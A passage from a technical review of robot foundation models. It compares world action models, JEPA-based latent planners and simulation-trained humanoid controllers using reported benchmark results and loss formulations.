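LingBot-VA, from the Chinese company Robbyant, joins video prediction and action prediction less tightly. Its video model predicts each frame from earlier frames only, and an action head takes the features the model forms in the process as input. Version 2.0 predicts the next features while the robot is still carrying out the current actions, then corrects the prediction with the latest camera image. FastWAM predicts video only during training, to shape the model's features, and doesn't generate future images when it runs on the robot.

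Cosmos Policy is also built on a pretrained video generator but, unlike DreamZero, it lets the video and the actions have different amounts of noise during training. Ye and colleagues highlight its promising results on tasks with millimetre tolerances. DreamZero has trouble with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key, but Cosmos Policy's results suggest that this weakness may come more from DreamZero's training data than from the use of a video backbone.

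NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is a larger departure, because one model handles text, images, video, audio and actions. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the model was trained on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples from robot arms, driving and other sources. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*, the model consists of a reasoning transformer, which analyses the scene, and a generation transformer, which turns that analysis into video, a description or a trajectory.

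NVIDIA has made two robot policies by training Cosmos 3 further on DROID. The Nano policy runs on a workstation, and the Edge policy runs on the robot's own computer. Both output actions and can optionally generate a video of the expected result. topicqueue's *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot* explains that in the Edge model, the reasoner produces its output token by token, as a language model does, while a diffusion generator produces a chunk of 32 actions. The newsletter leaves open whether a 4-billion-parameter model is good enough to control a robot directly, rather than help another policy plan.

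Cosmos 3, like π0.7, makes the distinction between VLAs and WAMs less clear. Physical Intelligence added an image generator to a policy with a VLM backbone, while NVIDIA put something like a VLM inside a world model. Both systems include text and video. The remaining difference is that the features that shape the robot's movement come from a VLM in π0.7 and from a video generator in Cosmos 3.

### GR00T 2

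NVIDIA has moved its main robot model from a VLA design, used in GR00T N1, to a WAM built on Cosmos. The company introduced the new model, GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. It uses a single diffusion transformer to predict future images and actions together. When the robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model predicts both how the arm should move and what will happen when the part touches the slot.

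The largest change is in the training data. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives NVIDIA's figures: about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. The grippers are robot hands that a person holds and operates directly, so these demonstrations don't need a robot either. Teleoperation makes up only about 5% of the total but is still more than twice what π0 had, so the human video adds to a large stock of robot data rather than replacing it.

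When NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on more human video, the model's average progress on 72 tasks with physical robots rose from 50% to 70%. This is probably the best evidence so far that robots can learn from large amounts of video of people. It is weaker evidence for video backbones, because NVIDIA varied the amount of video but not the kind of model. VLAs can use human video too, as π0.7 did.

GR00T 2 can also learn a particular task from a person or another robot, using a method NVIDIA calls X-Adapt. In one chemistry experiment, a robot learned from human demonstrations to line a funnel with filter paper and wet it, without any teleoperated recordings of the task. It succeeded in 65% of attempts. A YAM arm learned to assemble a toy truck by training on demonstrations recorded with a handheld gripper, and it succeeded in 60%. The robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements,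 as 易 points out. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* describes transfer between very different bodies as an open problem.

On 50 tasks that the test robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts with no demonstration, 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. Five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of robot data, and the additional training takes about half an hour on one high-end consumer graphics card. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement, confirms the 71% and the 95% but reports the test without demonstrations differently, saying that the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The two results are compatible, because a robot can complete 80% of the tasks at least once and still fail in 60% of its attempts.

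The 40% figure reflects generalization, while the 95% measures how quickly the model learns, which may matter more to a factory that can spare someone for three minutes. Docca also places GR00T 2 among the top three VLAs and WAMs on four benchmarks, including RoboLab and RoboDojo. For jobs with many steps, NVIDIA runs GR00T 2 under a reasoning model that plans the work and checks the results.

### Jim Fan's argument and NVIDIA's interest in it

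Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, helped lead the DreamZero project, whose paper sets out the case that he and others make against VLAs. A VLA can carry a can of cola to a picture of Taylor Swift, whom it knows from web data, but it can't untie a shoelace unless it has been trained on a recording of a robot doing so. They argue that a VLA needs more robot data for each new kind of movement, while a video generator has already learned from many videos of people using their hands. Because human video is so plentiful, they expect policies that can learn from it to keep improving after VLAs run short of robot recordings.

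At the Austin conference, Fan was also responding to a different rival, general reasoning models that control robots directly. 易 reports that Fan opened by joking that winter was coming for robotics researchers because models such as GPT-6 Astra had begun to do this. After presenting GR00T 2, Fan closed by saying that summer had arrived.

NVIDIA would profit if Fan is right. It sells the chips that developers use to train and run these models, and video backbones need a lot of computing power. DreamZero ran on two of the company's data-centre processors, while many VLAs run on a consumer graphics card. NVIDIA also planned to give away the weights of GR00T 2 in December, which would encourage robot makers to build on its hardware and simulators. It backs some of the firms that use its technology. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists the South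 Korean company RLWRLD as both a partner and a planned investment.

This interest is a reason to be careful with NVIDIA's broader claims, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and VLA developers buy the company's chips as well. Before the release, NVIDIA advertised that GR00T 2 helps robots succeed at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading VLAs. DreamZero's similar ratio was for partial progress, not success.

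### When the predicted future is wrong

If web video teaches a model how to do things, the model should be able to generate a video of a robot doing a task that no robot performs in its training data, and the robot should be able to use that video as a plan. Zhao, Ye and colleagues at Renmin University of China and the delivery company Meituan tested this in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026). In most world action models, a failure could come from the predicted video or from the part that turns it into actions. To separate the two, they kept one inverse dynamics model fixed and changed only the images it received.

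That model, called AoE, learned from 9,637 hours of robot recordings. Given two frames, it estimates where the gripper starts and ends in the picture, how its depth and orientation change, and whether it opens or closes. Ordinary geometry then converts these estimates into positions for the robot, using the camera's known location. Describing movement from the camera's viewpoint was essential. A version that predicted positions in the robot's own coordinates fitted its training data better but succeeded in 0.0% of attempts on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 29.2% for AoE.

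On LIBERO tasks that Zhao and colleagues had kept out of training, replaying the recorded commands succeeded 72.3% of the time. When AoE instead inferred the commands from the recorded images, it succeeded 57.0% of the time, so the inverse dynamics model worked fairly well on tasks it hadn't seen. Replacing the recorded images with videos from two generators trained on other LIBERO tasks cut success to 0.3% with Wan2.2 and 0.4% with Cosmos. Even with 50 tries at each task, the success rates were only 4.6% and 5.9%.

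The generated videos looked plausible at a glance, with good backgrounds, but the gripper often looked flat, its fingers took impossible shapes, and objects appeared that weren't in the scene. Video training measures error across the whole image, and the gripper occupies only a small part of it. A fingertip two centimetres out of place therefore barely changes the overall error, even though it determines whether the robot picks up the cup.

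The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is to penalise the errors that matter for movement. Their VITA loss passes the generated frame ô′ through AoE and compares the result with two targets, the output f(o, o′) that AoE gives for the recorded frame and the true value v* from the recorded action:

L_VITA = E ‖ f(o, ô′) − f(o, o′) ‖² + E ‖ f(o, ô′) − v* ‖²

AoE stays frozen, and the corrections pass through it into the video generator. For a small error Δ in the picture, the part of the loss that compares the generated frame with the recorded one is approximately

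Δᵀ E[JᵀJ] Δ

where J measures how strongly AoE's output responds to each part of the image. An error in the wallpaper leaves the inferred action unchanged, so it costs almost nothing. An error at the fingertips changes the action and costs a lot.

With this loss, success on the unfamiliar LIBERO tasks rose from 0.3% to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and from 0.4% to 51.7% for Cosmos, not far below the 57.0% achieved with recorded images. On the harder version of RoboTwin, Wan2.2 improved from 1.3% to 40.4%. AoE both trained the generator and interpreted its videos, so the generator might have learned to produce whatever AoE interprets correctly. This concern applies less to the results for complete WAMs, because they don't use AoE once the robot is running. LingBot-VA, trained on standard LIBERO scenes and tested on the perturbed scenes in LIBERO-Plus, improved from 35.1% to 47.2%.

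The 35.1% is itself a problem for the case for video backbones. Knowledge of how the world moves was not enough to make LingBot-VA robust to a new viewpoint. It scored 98.5% on undisturbed LIBERO but 9.5% when the camera moved, below the 15.8% that π0 scored under the same kind of change.

Three differences may help explain the gap between near-zero success and DreamZero's 39.5% on new tasks. DreamZero's score counts partial progress, and its training on 500 hours of varied work gave it many more chances to learn what its own grippers look like. It also generates video and commands together, so the commands don't depend on a finished video. Ye and colleagues also traced most failures to the video, but the two papers differ on the remedy. Ye and colleagues expect better generators to fix the problem, but a generator can produce much more convincing video without drawing grippers any more accurately.

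VITA also brings back some of the dependence on robot data that video backbones were supposed to reduce. LingBot-VA did worse with VITA than without it until AoE had been trained on between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of robot recordings, and the full 9,637 hours is about as much as π0 was trained on. Developers could train a model like AoE once and reuse it, which eases the burden. FastWAM also gained 4.4 points on LIBERO-Plus from the loss, although it never generates future images on the robot. For FastWAM at least, predicted video is useful for training better features.

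## The case for planning with predicted features instead of generated video

World action models generate every pixel of a predicted scene, including parts that make no difference to the robot. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, considers that a mistake. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts a scene's compressed features instead of its pixels and doesn't reason in words. A robot carrying a cup past a window has to predict where the cup will go, but the leaves outside can move in countless ways that don't affect the task. A video generator has to draw the leaves anyway, while a JEPA can omit them.

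The proposal depends on the hypothesis, stated in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), that the future is easier to predict in a learned feature space than in raw images, and that features chosen for being predictable will also be meaningful. LeCun adds that a robot should choose its actions by search, as a latent planner does. But a robot could use predicted features without search, as several of the newest systems do.

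### Learning to predict features

The best-known test of both ideas dates from June 2025, when Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, trained a model on more than a million hours of web video. The program hides patches of each clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a smaller network, the predictor, has to fill in the features of the hidden ones. The loss is

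L = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg[Ē(y)] ‖₁

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder and P the predictor. The bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's, and sg is the same stop-gradient operator that knowledge insulation uses. Both precautions guard against collapse. An encoder that gave every video the same features would make prediction perfect and the features useless.

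This stage teaches the model how scenes tend to change, but not what a motor command does. For the second stage, called V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), Assran and colleagues froze the 1-billion-parameter encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. Four times per second of video, the predictor receives the current features, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the features of the next frame. An action is a change in the gripper's position, angle or opening. In part of the training, the predictor predicts two steps ahead from its own output, so that it learns to handle errors in that output.

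The recordings included failures, and the researchers used no labels showing what the task was or whether it succeeded. π0.7 relied on labels to learn from poor recordings, but a model that predicts the consequences of actions doesn't need them, because it can learn as much from a dropped cup as from one the robot holds on to.

### Planning one movement

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished result. The encoder turns it into goal features z_g. Given the current features z and the gripper's state s, the planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

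D(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

The real features form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all. A simplified example has only two numbers, one for the gripper's position and one for the cup's. The current features are (0, 1) and the goal is (2, 1), so the gripper should move and the cup should stay. In this example, the predictor has learned that moving the gripper one centimetre to the right adds 0.5 to the gripper's number.

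The planner starts with four candidate moves: 6 cm left, 2 cm left, 2 cm right and 6 cm right. Their predicted features are (−3, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1), at distances of 5, 3, 1 and 1 from the goal. The planner keeps the best two moves, whose average is 4 cm right, and draws new candidates around that average. Moving 4 cm right gives predicted features of (2, 1), at distance 0. The robot makes that move, takes a new picture and plans again.

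This procedure is the cross-entropy method. V-JEPA 2-AC draws 800 candidates, keeps the best 10 and repeats the cycle 10 times for every action. Replanning compensates for much of the inaccuracy. In one test the gripper needed to move 10 cm, but the predicted distance was lowest at about 5 cm. The direction was right, so later steps could cover the remaining distance.

### The 2025 robot experiments

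Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, with one ordinary camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, an open robot policy from 2024 that they had trained further on DROID to follow goal images. In the second laboratory they also built a planner around an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generator, and gave it the same kind of search. The success rates there, from ten trials each, were:

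| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |

On the same consumer graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans with predicted features, took 16 seconds to choose an action. The Cosmos planner, which generates video, took four minutes, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. Picking up and placing an object took 18 actions, which comes to about five minutes of planning for V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour for Cosmos.

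These figures are strong evidence against generating a video for every candidate action. They are less relevant to world action models such as DreamZero, which generate only one future and don't search. The comparison with imitation is dated, because Octo is much weaker than π0.5. With ten trials, a difference of 20 points could also easily be chance.

### Goals that take more than one step

For pick-and-place, the robot received three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result. The two-number example shows why it needed them. If the goal is (0, 2), with the cup moved and the gripper back where it started, doing nothing leaves a distance of 1. Moving 2 cm towards the cup without touching it changes the gripper's number to 1 and raises the distance to 2, so a planner that predicts only one step ahead will keep the robot still. The planner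 has to predict far enough ahead to include the cup moving, but prediction errors build up with each step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. With ten options per step, eight steps allow 100 million sequences.

LeCun's full proposal addresses this with a hierarchical JEPA. As summarised in *VJEPA* (2026), a separate paper despite its name, the model would predict at several levels and timescales, so a robot could plan coarsely over minutes and finely over fractions of a second. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts at only one level.

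Better features help somewhat. The original loss covers only the hidden patches, so it does little to make the encoder record local detail in the visible ones. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended the loss to visible patches, which improved how well the model captures depth. On the same cup tasks, grasping success rose from 60% to 70%, and to 80% when planning eight steps ahead, while the older model got worse with longer plans. Each rate again comes from ten tests, so the gain from 60% to 80% is two more successful grasps. The remaining failures came from the gripper, which closed too early or opened slightly on the way. On a data-centre processor, planning an action took 3 seconds with the short horizon and 14 seconds with the long one.

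The newest and largest test, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of data from 12 kinds of robot, more than a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2-AC had. The planner receives a single picture of the final result. In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order as training compute grew. Models learned to move the arm at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, to get around an obstacle at about 10²¹, and to push an object to a target, the kind of task in the (0, 2) example, at about 10²². Performance on the obstacle task improved reliably with scale only when models trained on chains of their own predictions that were ten steps long instead of two.

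The prediction error also follows a formula. With C for compute,

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where A, α and γ are fitted constants and E is the error that no amount of compute removes. Zholus and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely. This is a real advantage for a developer deciding what to train next. But the fit also puts the largest models close to E, and the researchers expect further progress to need more varied robot data and not just more parameters. Latent planners may therefore face the same shortage as everyone else.

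On a real Franka arm, the 8-billion-parameter RoboJEPA model grasped objects in 67% of attempts and lifted them in 50%, compared with 5% and 0% for π0.5. π0.5 did better on pick-and-place, succeeding in 53% of attempts to RoboJEPA's 27%. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because π0.5 received text and RoboJEPA received a picture. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the verb is rare in DROID. If so, the result shows one benefit of goal images, which don't depend on the words in the training data. The pick-and-place result matters more for household work, where most jobs have several stages.

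### Cameras, pictures and instructions

V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the camera image which way is "left" for the robot, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. They also found that the directions the model inferred rotated almost in proportion to the camera's angle around the table. This error is regular enough that the robot could correct it by making random movements, comparing them with what the model infers, and rotating later commands to match, though they didn't do this in their experiments. RoboJEPA adds a wrist camera.

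The need for goal images is a more basic obstacle. To make theirs, Zholus and colleagues ran a preset robot motion and placed the object by hand, so the result had to be staged before the robot could produce it. That is tolerable in a laboratory but impractical in a home, where someone would have to put the dishes away to photograph the goal. Neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor RoboJEPA accepts text. An image generator could turn an instruction into a goal image, as BAGEL does for π0.7, and generating one image takes far less computation than generating a video for each candidate plan. But the robot would then depend on generated pixels and on a language model to determine what they should show.

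Search can also fail because a planner that tries thousands of actions will tend to find those for which the predictor's forecast is too optimistic. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, reports this problem and addresses it by training a policy alongside the predictor and searching over the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. The planner then chooses among movements that are plausible under the policy, and performance improves. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a similar hybrid, in which one network predicts both outcomes and actions, and the robot can either carry out the proposed actions directly or refine them by planning. RoboJEPA has no such policy and draws its candidate actions uniformly at random.

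### Predicted features without the search

Other researchers have kept the features and dropped the planner. The simplest way, which *JEPA-VLA* (2026) describes, is to feed V-JEPA 2's features into an existing VLA as an extra input. VLA-JEPA and JEPA-WAM go further and make the prediction of features part of training. Both add a term to the usual action loss:

L = L_action + λ · L_future

L_future measures how far the network's prediction is from the features that a frozen V-JEPA encoder computes from later frames of the recording, and λ sets the weight of L_future.

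*VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL, an ordinary VLM, as its backbone. The backbone takes the current images and the instruction and outputs a few vectors, which a separate predictor uses to forecast future features. The forecast can succeed only if the vectors describe what is about to change. Earlier methods often gave the network the future frame as input too, so it could copy the answer into the vectors. VLA-JEPA uses future frames only as targets. Like DreamZero, it can learn from video without motor commands, and its training data included 220,000 videos of people handling objects and 76,000 robot recordings. A flow-matching expert produces the robot's movement.

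*JEPA-WAM* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder for the policy's visual input too. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, processes the encoder's features and the instruction. The model is trained to predict a joint encoding of the present and future frames, which emphasises what changes between them. The developers remove the prediction branch before the policy runs on a robot, and each inference takes 85 milliseconds.

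Lin and colleagues also found that, on LIBERO-Plus, replacing two standard image encoders with V-JEPA raised success from 73.2% to 77.0% without any prediction, and adding prediction raised it to 79.2%. More of the gain therefore came from the features than from prediction. When the wording of instructions changed, the full model succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the version with standard encoders. Adding the same loss to π0.5 raised its average score on five real two-armed tasks from 77.5% to 90.3%, and from 72.5% to 84.7% when backgrounds or object positions changed.

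In these systems, feature prediction is a training method. VLA-JEPA is a VLA by the usual definition, π0.5 remains one after the extra training, and JEPA-WAM is still built around a language model despite its name. The method can also be used with different backbones. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loss to image generators, image encoders and VLMs. If LeCun's idea spreads this way, it will strengthen VLAs more than replace them.

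*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rival and uses neither a VLM nor a video generator. The 0.9-billion-parameter policy consists of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, a predictor and an action expert, with a frozen T5 text encoder for the instruction. The predictor still runs on the robot after training and shapes each action, but the policy does not search over candidate actions. Zhang and colleagues first trained the predictor on DROID videos and their instructions, without the motor commands. This raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 79.25% to 91.50%, whereas training longer on the task demonstrations reached only 81.64%. On two real two-armed tasks, success rose from 45% to 80%.

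So a policy can do well on these tests without inheriting a VLM, but it needs another way to learn what words refer to. V-JEPA was trained only on video and T5 only on text, so V-JEPA Policy can learn to connect "cup" to the sight of a cup only from captioned robot recordings. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to words much more broadly, and it answered questions about videos well, but they did this by attaching it to a language model with 8 billion parameters and training the two together on 88.5 million images and videos with text.

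## The case for simulation-trained and purpose-built controllers

VLAs, world action models and latent planners all learn about movement from recordings of robots or people, but legged robots mostly learn to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Falling in simulation doesn't damage the robot, and walking is easy to score. Walking is also fairly easy to simulate because the robot consists of rigid parts with known masses, touches the world mainly with its feet, and can keep its balance using joint angles and a motion sensor, without camera images.

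Some developers think that if a small network can learn to run and jump from practice alone, there is little reason to start a robot policy from a model trained on web text or video.

### Half a million simulated robots

NVIDIA's SONIC is a whole-body controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (*SONIC*, 2025) trained it on 128 graphics processors, each simulating 4,096 robots at once. In each training cycle, the robots ran the current policy for 24 steps, about half a second. The training algorithm then made actions more likely if they had earned more reward than expected, and less likely if they had earned less. The 50,000 cycles took a week and gave the robots a total of about 400 years of simulated practice, whereas the robot recordings used to train RT-2 took about 18 robot-years to collect.

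The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. SONIC uses γ = 0.99 and takes 50 steps a second, so a reward one second away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. A step that causes a stumble a second later therefore lowers the total, even if it looked good at the time.

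### How a weight changes a gait

A simple reward for walking might have three terms:

r = exp(−(v − v\*)² / 0.25) + 0.5u − we

Here v is the robot's speed and v\* the commanded speed, both in metres per second. The value of u is 1 while the robot is upright and 0 once it has fallen. The effort e is 1 for a full stride, and the weight w sets the penalty for effort.

Suppose the command is 1 metre per second and the robot has found three ways to behave. It can stride at full speed, shuffle at 0.7 metres per second with an effort of 0.4, or stand still with no effort. With these invented numbers, the reward per step is:

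| Effort weight w | Stride | Shuffle | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

When the effort penalty has a weight of 0.2, the robot learns to stride. At 1 it learns to shuffle, and at 2 it ignores the command and stands still, because standing still earns the reward for staying upright without incurring the effort penalty. The behavior changes at weights of about 0.5 and 1.7. The formula has no term for shuffling, so a designer might discover the problem only by watching the robot.

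A reward for walking is also useless for teaching a robot to dance or get up from the floor, and writing a new one for each skill takes a lot of work. Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the robot for copying human movements from 611 hours of motion capture. Seven terms compare the robot's position, orientation and speed with the person's, and five penalties discourage faults such as jerky commands. The term with the largest positive weight covers the head, wrists and ankles. If those points are 10 cm out of place, the robot earns only 37% of that term. One formula can cover thousands of movements because the recording specifies what the robot should do.

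### From the simulator to the robot

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, so developers vary its physics during training. For SONIC, Luo and colleagues varied the static friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6, moved the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 cm along an axis, and gave the robot random pushes. A policy that works under all these conditions has a good chance of working on a real floor, whose friction probably lies within the range used in training.

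The simulator also has information that the robot's sensors can't measure, such as the exact speed of its body. Many developers use this information to train a teacher policy, which learns quickly because it sees everything. They then train a student that receives only what the real robot can sense. The student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, and training reduces the difference:

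L = E[ ℓ( student(o₁, …, o_t), teacher(s_t) ) ]

The student receives the sensor readings o₁ to o_t, the teacher receives the full state s_t, and ℓ measures how far apart their actions are. The sequence of readings helps the student infer what it can't observe directly. For example, if a foot moves further than the leg's motion explains, the floor is probably slippery. The student should control the robot during training, because it then reaches difficult states that the teacher would have avoided and learns to recover from them.

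SONIC achieves much the same without a teacher. During training, a second network, the critic, receives the hidden state and estimates future reward. The policy receives only the movement to copy and noisy sensor readings from the last fifth of a second. The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

### Two humanoid controllers

SONIC's largest version has 42 million parameters, about one-seventieth the number in π0's backbone. It runs on the robot's own computer and sends target joint angles 50 times a second. On the physical G1, it completed 123 of 124 varied movements, with joints an average of 25.7 mm out of place, compared with 22.3 mm in simulation. A movement counted as a success if the heights of the pelvis, hands and feet stayed within 25 cm of the target, so the test measured balance and posture but not whether the robot drifted across the floor.

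SONIC also outperformed OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically for locomotion. In 200 simulated runs each, at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 and OpenHomie in 86. OpenHomie fell in most runs above about 2.5 metres per second. Training on many movements can therefore help even with a narrow task.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid-GPT*, went further and trained a transformer with up to 80.4 million parameters on 2 billion frames of movement. The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made it about five times as large by speeding up and slowing down clips. They grouped the clips by type of movement, trained a teacher on each group, and then trained one student to imitate all the teachers. *QTOP* (2026), a paper on training methods that need less computation, reports that there were 384 teachers and that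 training them used three quarters of a 15,000 processor-hour budget. The largest student succeeded on 92.6% of unfamiliar movements in simulation. A version with about a quarter of the parameters reached 90.4%, so the extra size helped only a little.

Both teams removed clips of people climbing stairs or sitting on chairs, because their simulated robots were trained on empty ground. The resulting controllers can copy a person's movements but can't locate stairs.

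### GRAIL and Isaac Lab 3.0

In November 2026, Docca described a shift from locomotion to manipulation at the Conference on Robot Learning. *GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a finalist for the conference's best-paper awards, adds objects and stairs to SONIC's training without teleoperation. It starts with a simulated scene containing an object and a human figure with the robot's proportions. A commercial video generator produces a clip of the figure handling the object, and software then reconstructs the movement in three dimensions. This is easier than with an ordinary video because the object's shape, the camera's position and the scale are already known.

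The reconstructed movement may still be physically impossible for the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy to reproduce such movements in simulation, with 1,024 simulated robots on each of 64 processors. To handle objects, the policy controls the hands and adjusts the commands sent to SONIC, which is left unchanged. It succeeded on 81.4% of test movements, compared with 45.0% without SONIC's earlier training and 39.7% for SONIC alone. SONIC alone copied the body movements most accurately, but picking something up requires information about the object's position as well as good balance.

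In the last step, a student learned to do the same using images from the robot's head camera. The physical G1 picked up five familiar objects in 84% of attempts and five new ones in 80%, with ten attempts per object. Success ranged from 100% for a spray can to 50% for a lint roller. A separate policy climbed stairs in 90% of attempts. GRAIL's video generator doesn't run on the robot. It only produces training data, as GR00T N1's did.

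Isaac Lab 3.0, the new version of NVIDIA's training software, extends simulation to soft materials and delicate tasks. It works more closely with Newton, a physics engine that can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints. In a test of camera-based dexterous manipulation, it trained policies up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with the older PhysX engine, but this doesn't show that the policies transfer better to real robots. The software can also apply reinforcement learning to large pretrained models. The company MicroAGI is using it to teach an arm controlled by GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables.

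### What is harder to simulate than a floor

Contact is difficult because small errors have large effects. Whether a carrot slips from a robot's fingers depends on friction across a small patch of skin, and a peg that is a millimetre out of line may not enter its hole. Even in SONIC's tests, the gap between simulation and reality was largest at the feet, where the average error rose from 29.0 to 53.7 mm. A walking robot can correct a misplaced foot with its next step, but a robot that drops a glass cannot correct the mistake.

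Soft objects add a different problem because they change shape. A simulator can describe the position and orientation of a rigid box with six numbers, but a shirt can fold at any point, so the simulator has to track thousands of points and the forces between them. It also needs a value for the fabric's stiffness, which varies from shirt to shirt.

Homes are harder still, because someone has to build every scene in simulation. *Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly automated this for the G1. An AI agent turned smartphone pictures of a room into a simulation, set the masses and friction, and tested the result by opening a cabinet and dropping objects. One scene with seven objects took 7 hours and 13 minutes and cost \$22.82. That is cheap for a laboratory that uses the same room for months, but a household robot would have to cope with rooms that nobody has reconstructed.

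Zero-HLM also shows how much simulated images can affect a real robot's performance. On a task that involved walking to a table and moving a banana, the robot succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts when the researchers trained its policy on conventional computer graphics, and in 7 when they used a background reconstructed from photographs. Walking hardly changed, but the number of successful grasps rose from 3 to 10.

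In a smaller test, a robot trained on 25 real demonstrations and 25 simulated ones succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the physical robot and replaced the simulated images in the training data with real camera images, keeping the simulated commands. After retraining, the robot succeeded in all 10 attempts. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the problem in this task was the simulated images rather than the simulated movements.

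GR00T N1.7, a VLA, completed three multi-step tasks in 66.7% of real-world attempts when trained only on simulated demonstrations, compared with 46.7% when trained on real ones. The simulated set had 800 demonstrations per task, and the real set had 100. With only 100 simulated demonstrations per task, the success rate was 43.3%, almost equal to that from real data, so the benefit came from the additional demonstrations, which were easier to produce in simulation. Because the policy was a VLA in every test, the result supports using simulated data but is not evidence against language backbones.

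### The case for networks built for the job

Purpose-built networks can learn from demonstrations instead of simulation. A diffusion policy is one example. It turns noise into an action chunk, much as π0's action expert does, but it is usually a small network trained on a single task. *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control* (2025) argues for compact specialists that work from camera images, because adapting a VLA with billions of parameters to a new robot body often takes expensive training. The paper acknowledges that a VLA may justify the expense by following instructions it has never seen.

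Humanoid makers also make a commercial case for purpose-built controllers. According to Sacra's *Action Models Drive Humanoid Advantage*, an investment-research summary, the company Foundation considers language reasoning cheap and widely available. A general model can already turn "bring me something healthy" into a list of steps. It is harder to produce the joint movements and grip forces needed to pick up an apple without dropping it. Foundation is therefore building its own action model, which it hopes will need less data than a VLA. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says that nothing off the shelf is any good. He has an interest in saying so, and his argument still assumes that a language model will plan the task.

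A purpose-built model can also be large. Toyota Research Institute's LBM team trained what it calls large behavior models, which extend diffusion policies to many tasks and don't start from a VLM. They learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, mostly of robots. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares these models with similar single-task policies. The comparison included 1,800 real-world trials, run by people who didn't know which policy was controlling the robot.

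After further training on each task, the general model did better overall than the specialists, both in simulation and on real robots. Under normal conditions, it was clearly better on only 3 of 16 simulated tasks that had been part of its original training, but when the team changed the conditions, it was clearly better on 10 of 16. Without the further training, it was no better than the specialists overall, and on real robots it was sometimes worse. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have lowered the general model's performance.

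These results count against small specialists, but they also weaken the case for VLAs. They show that training on many tasks makes a robot policy more robust even if it doesn't start from a VLM. So when a VLA beats a small specialist, the reason may be its varied robot data rather than its language backbone.

### Specialists against VLAs

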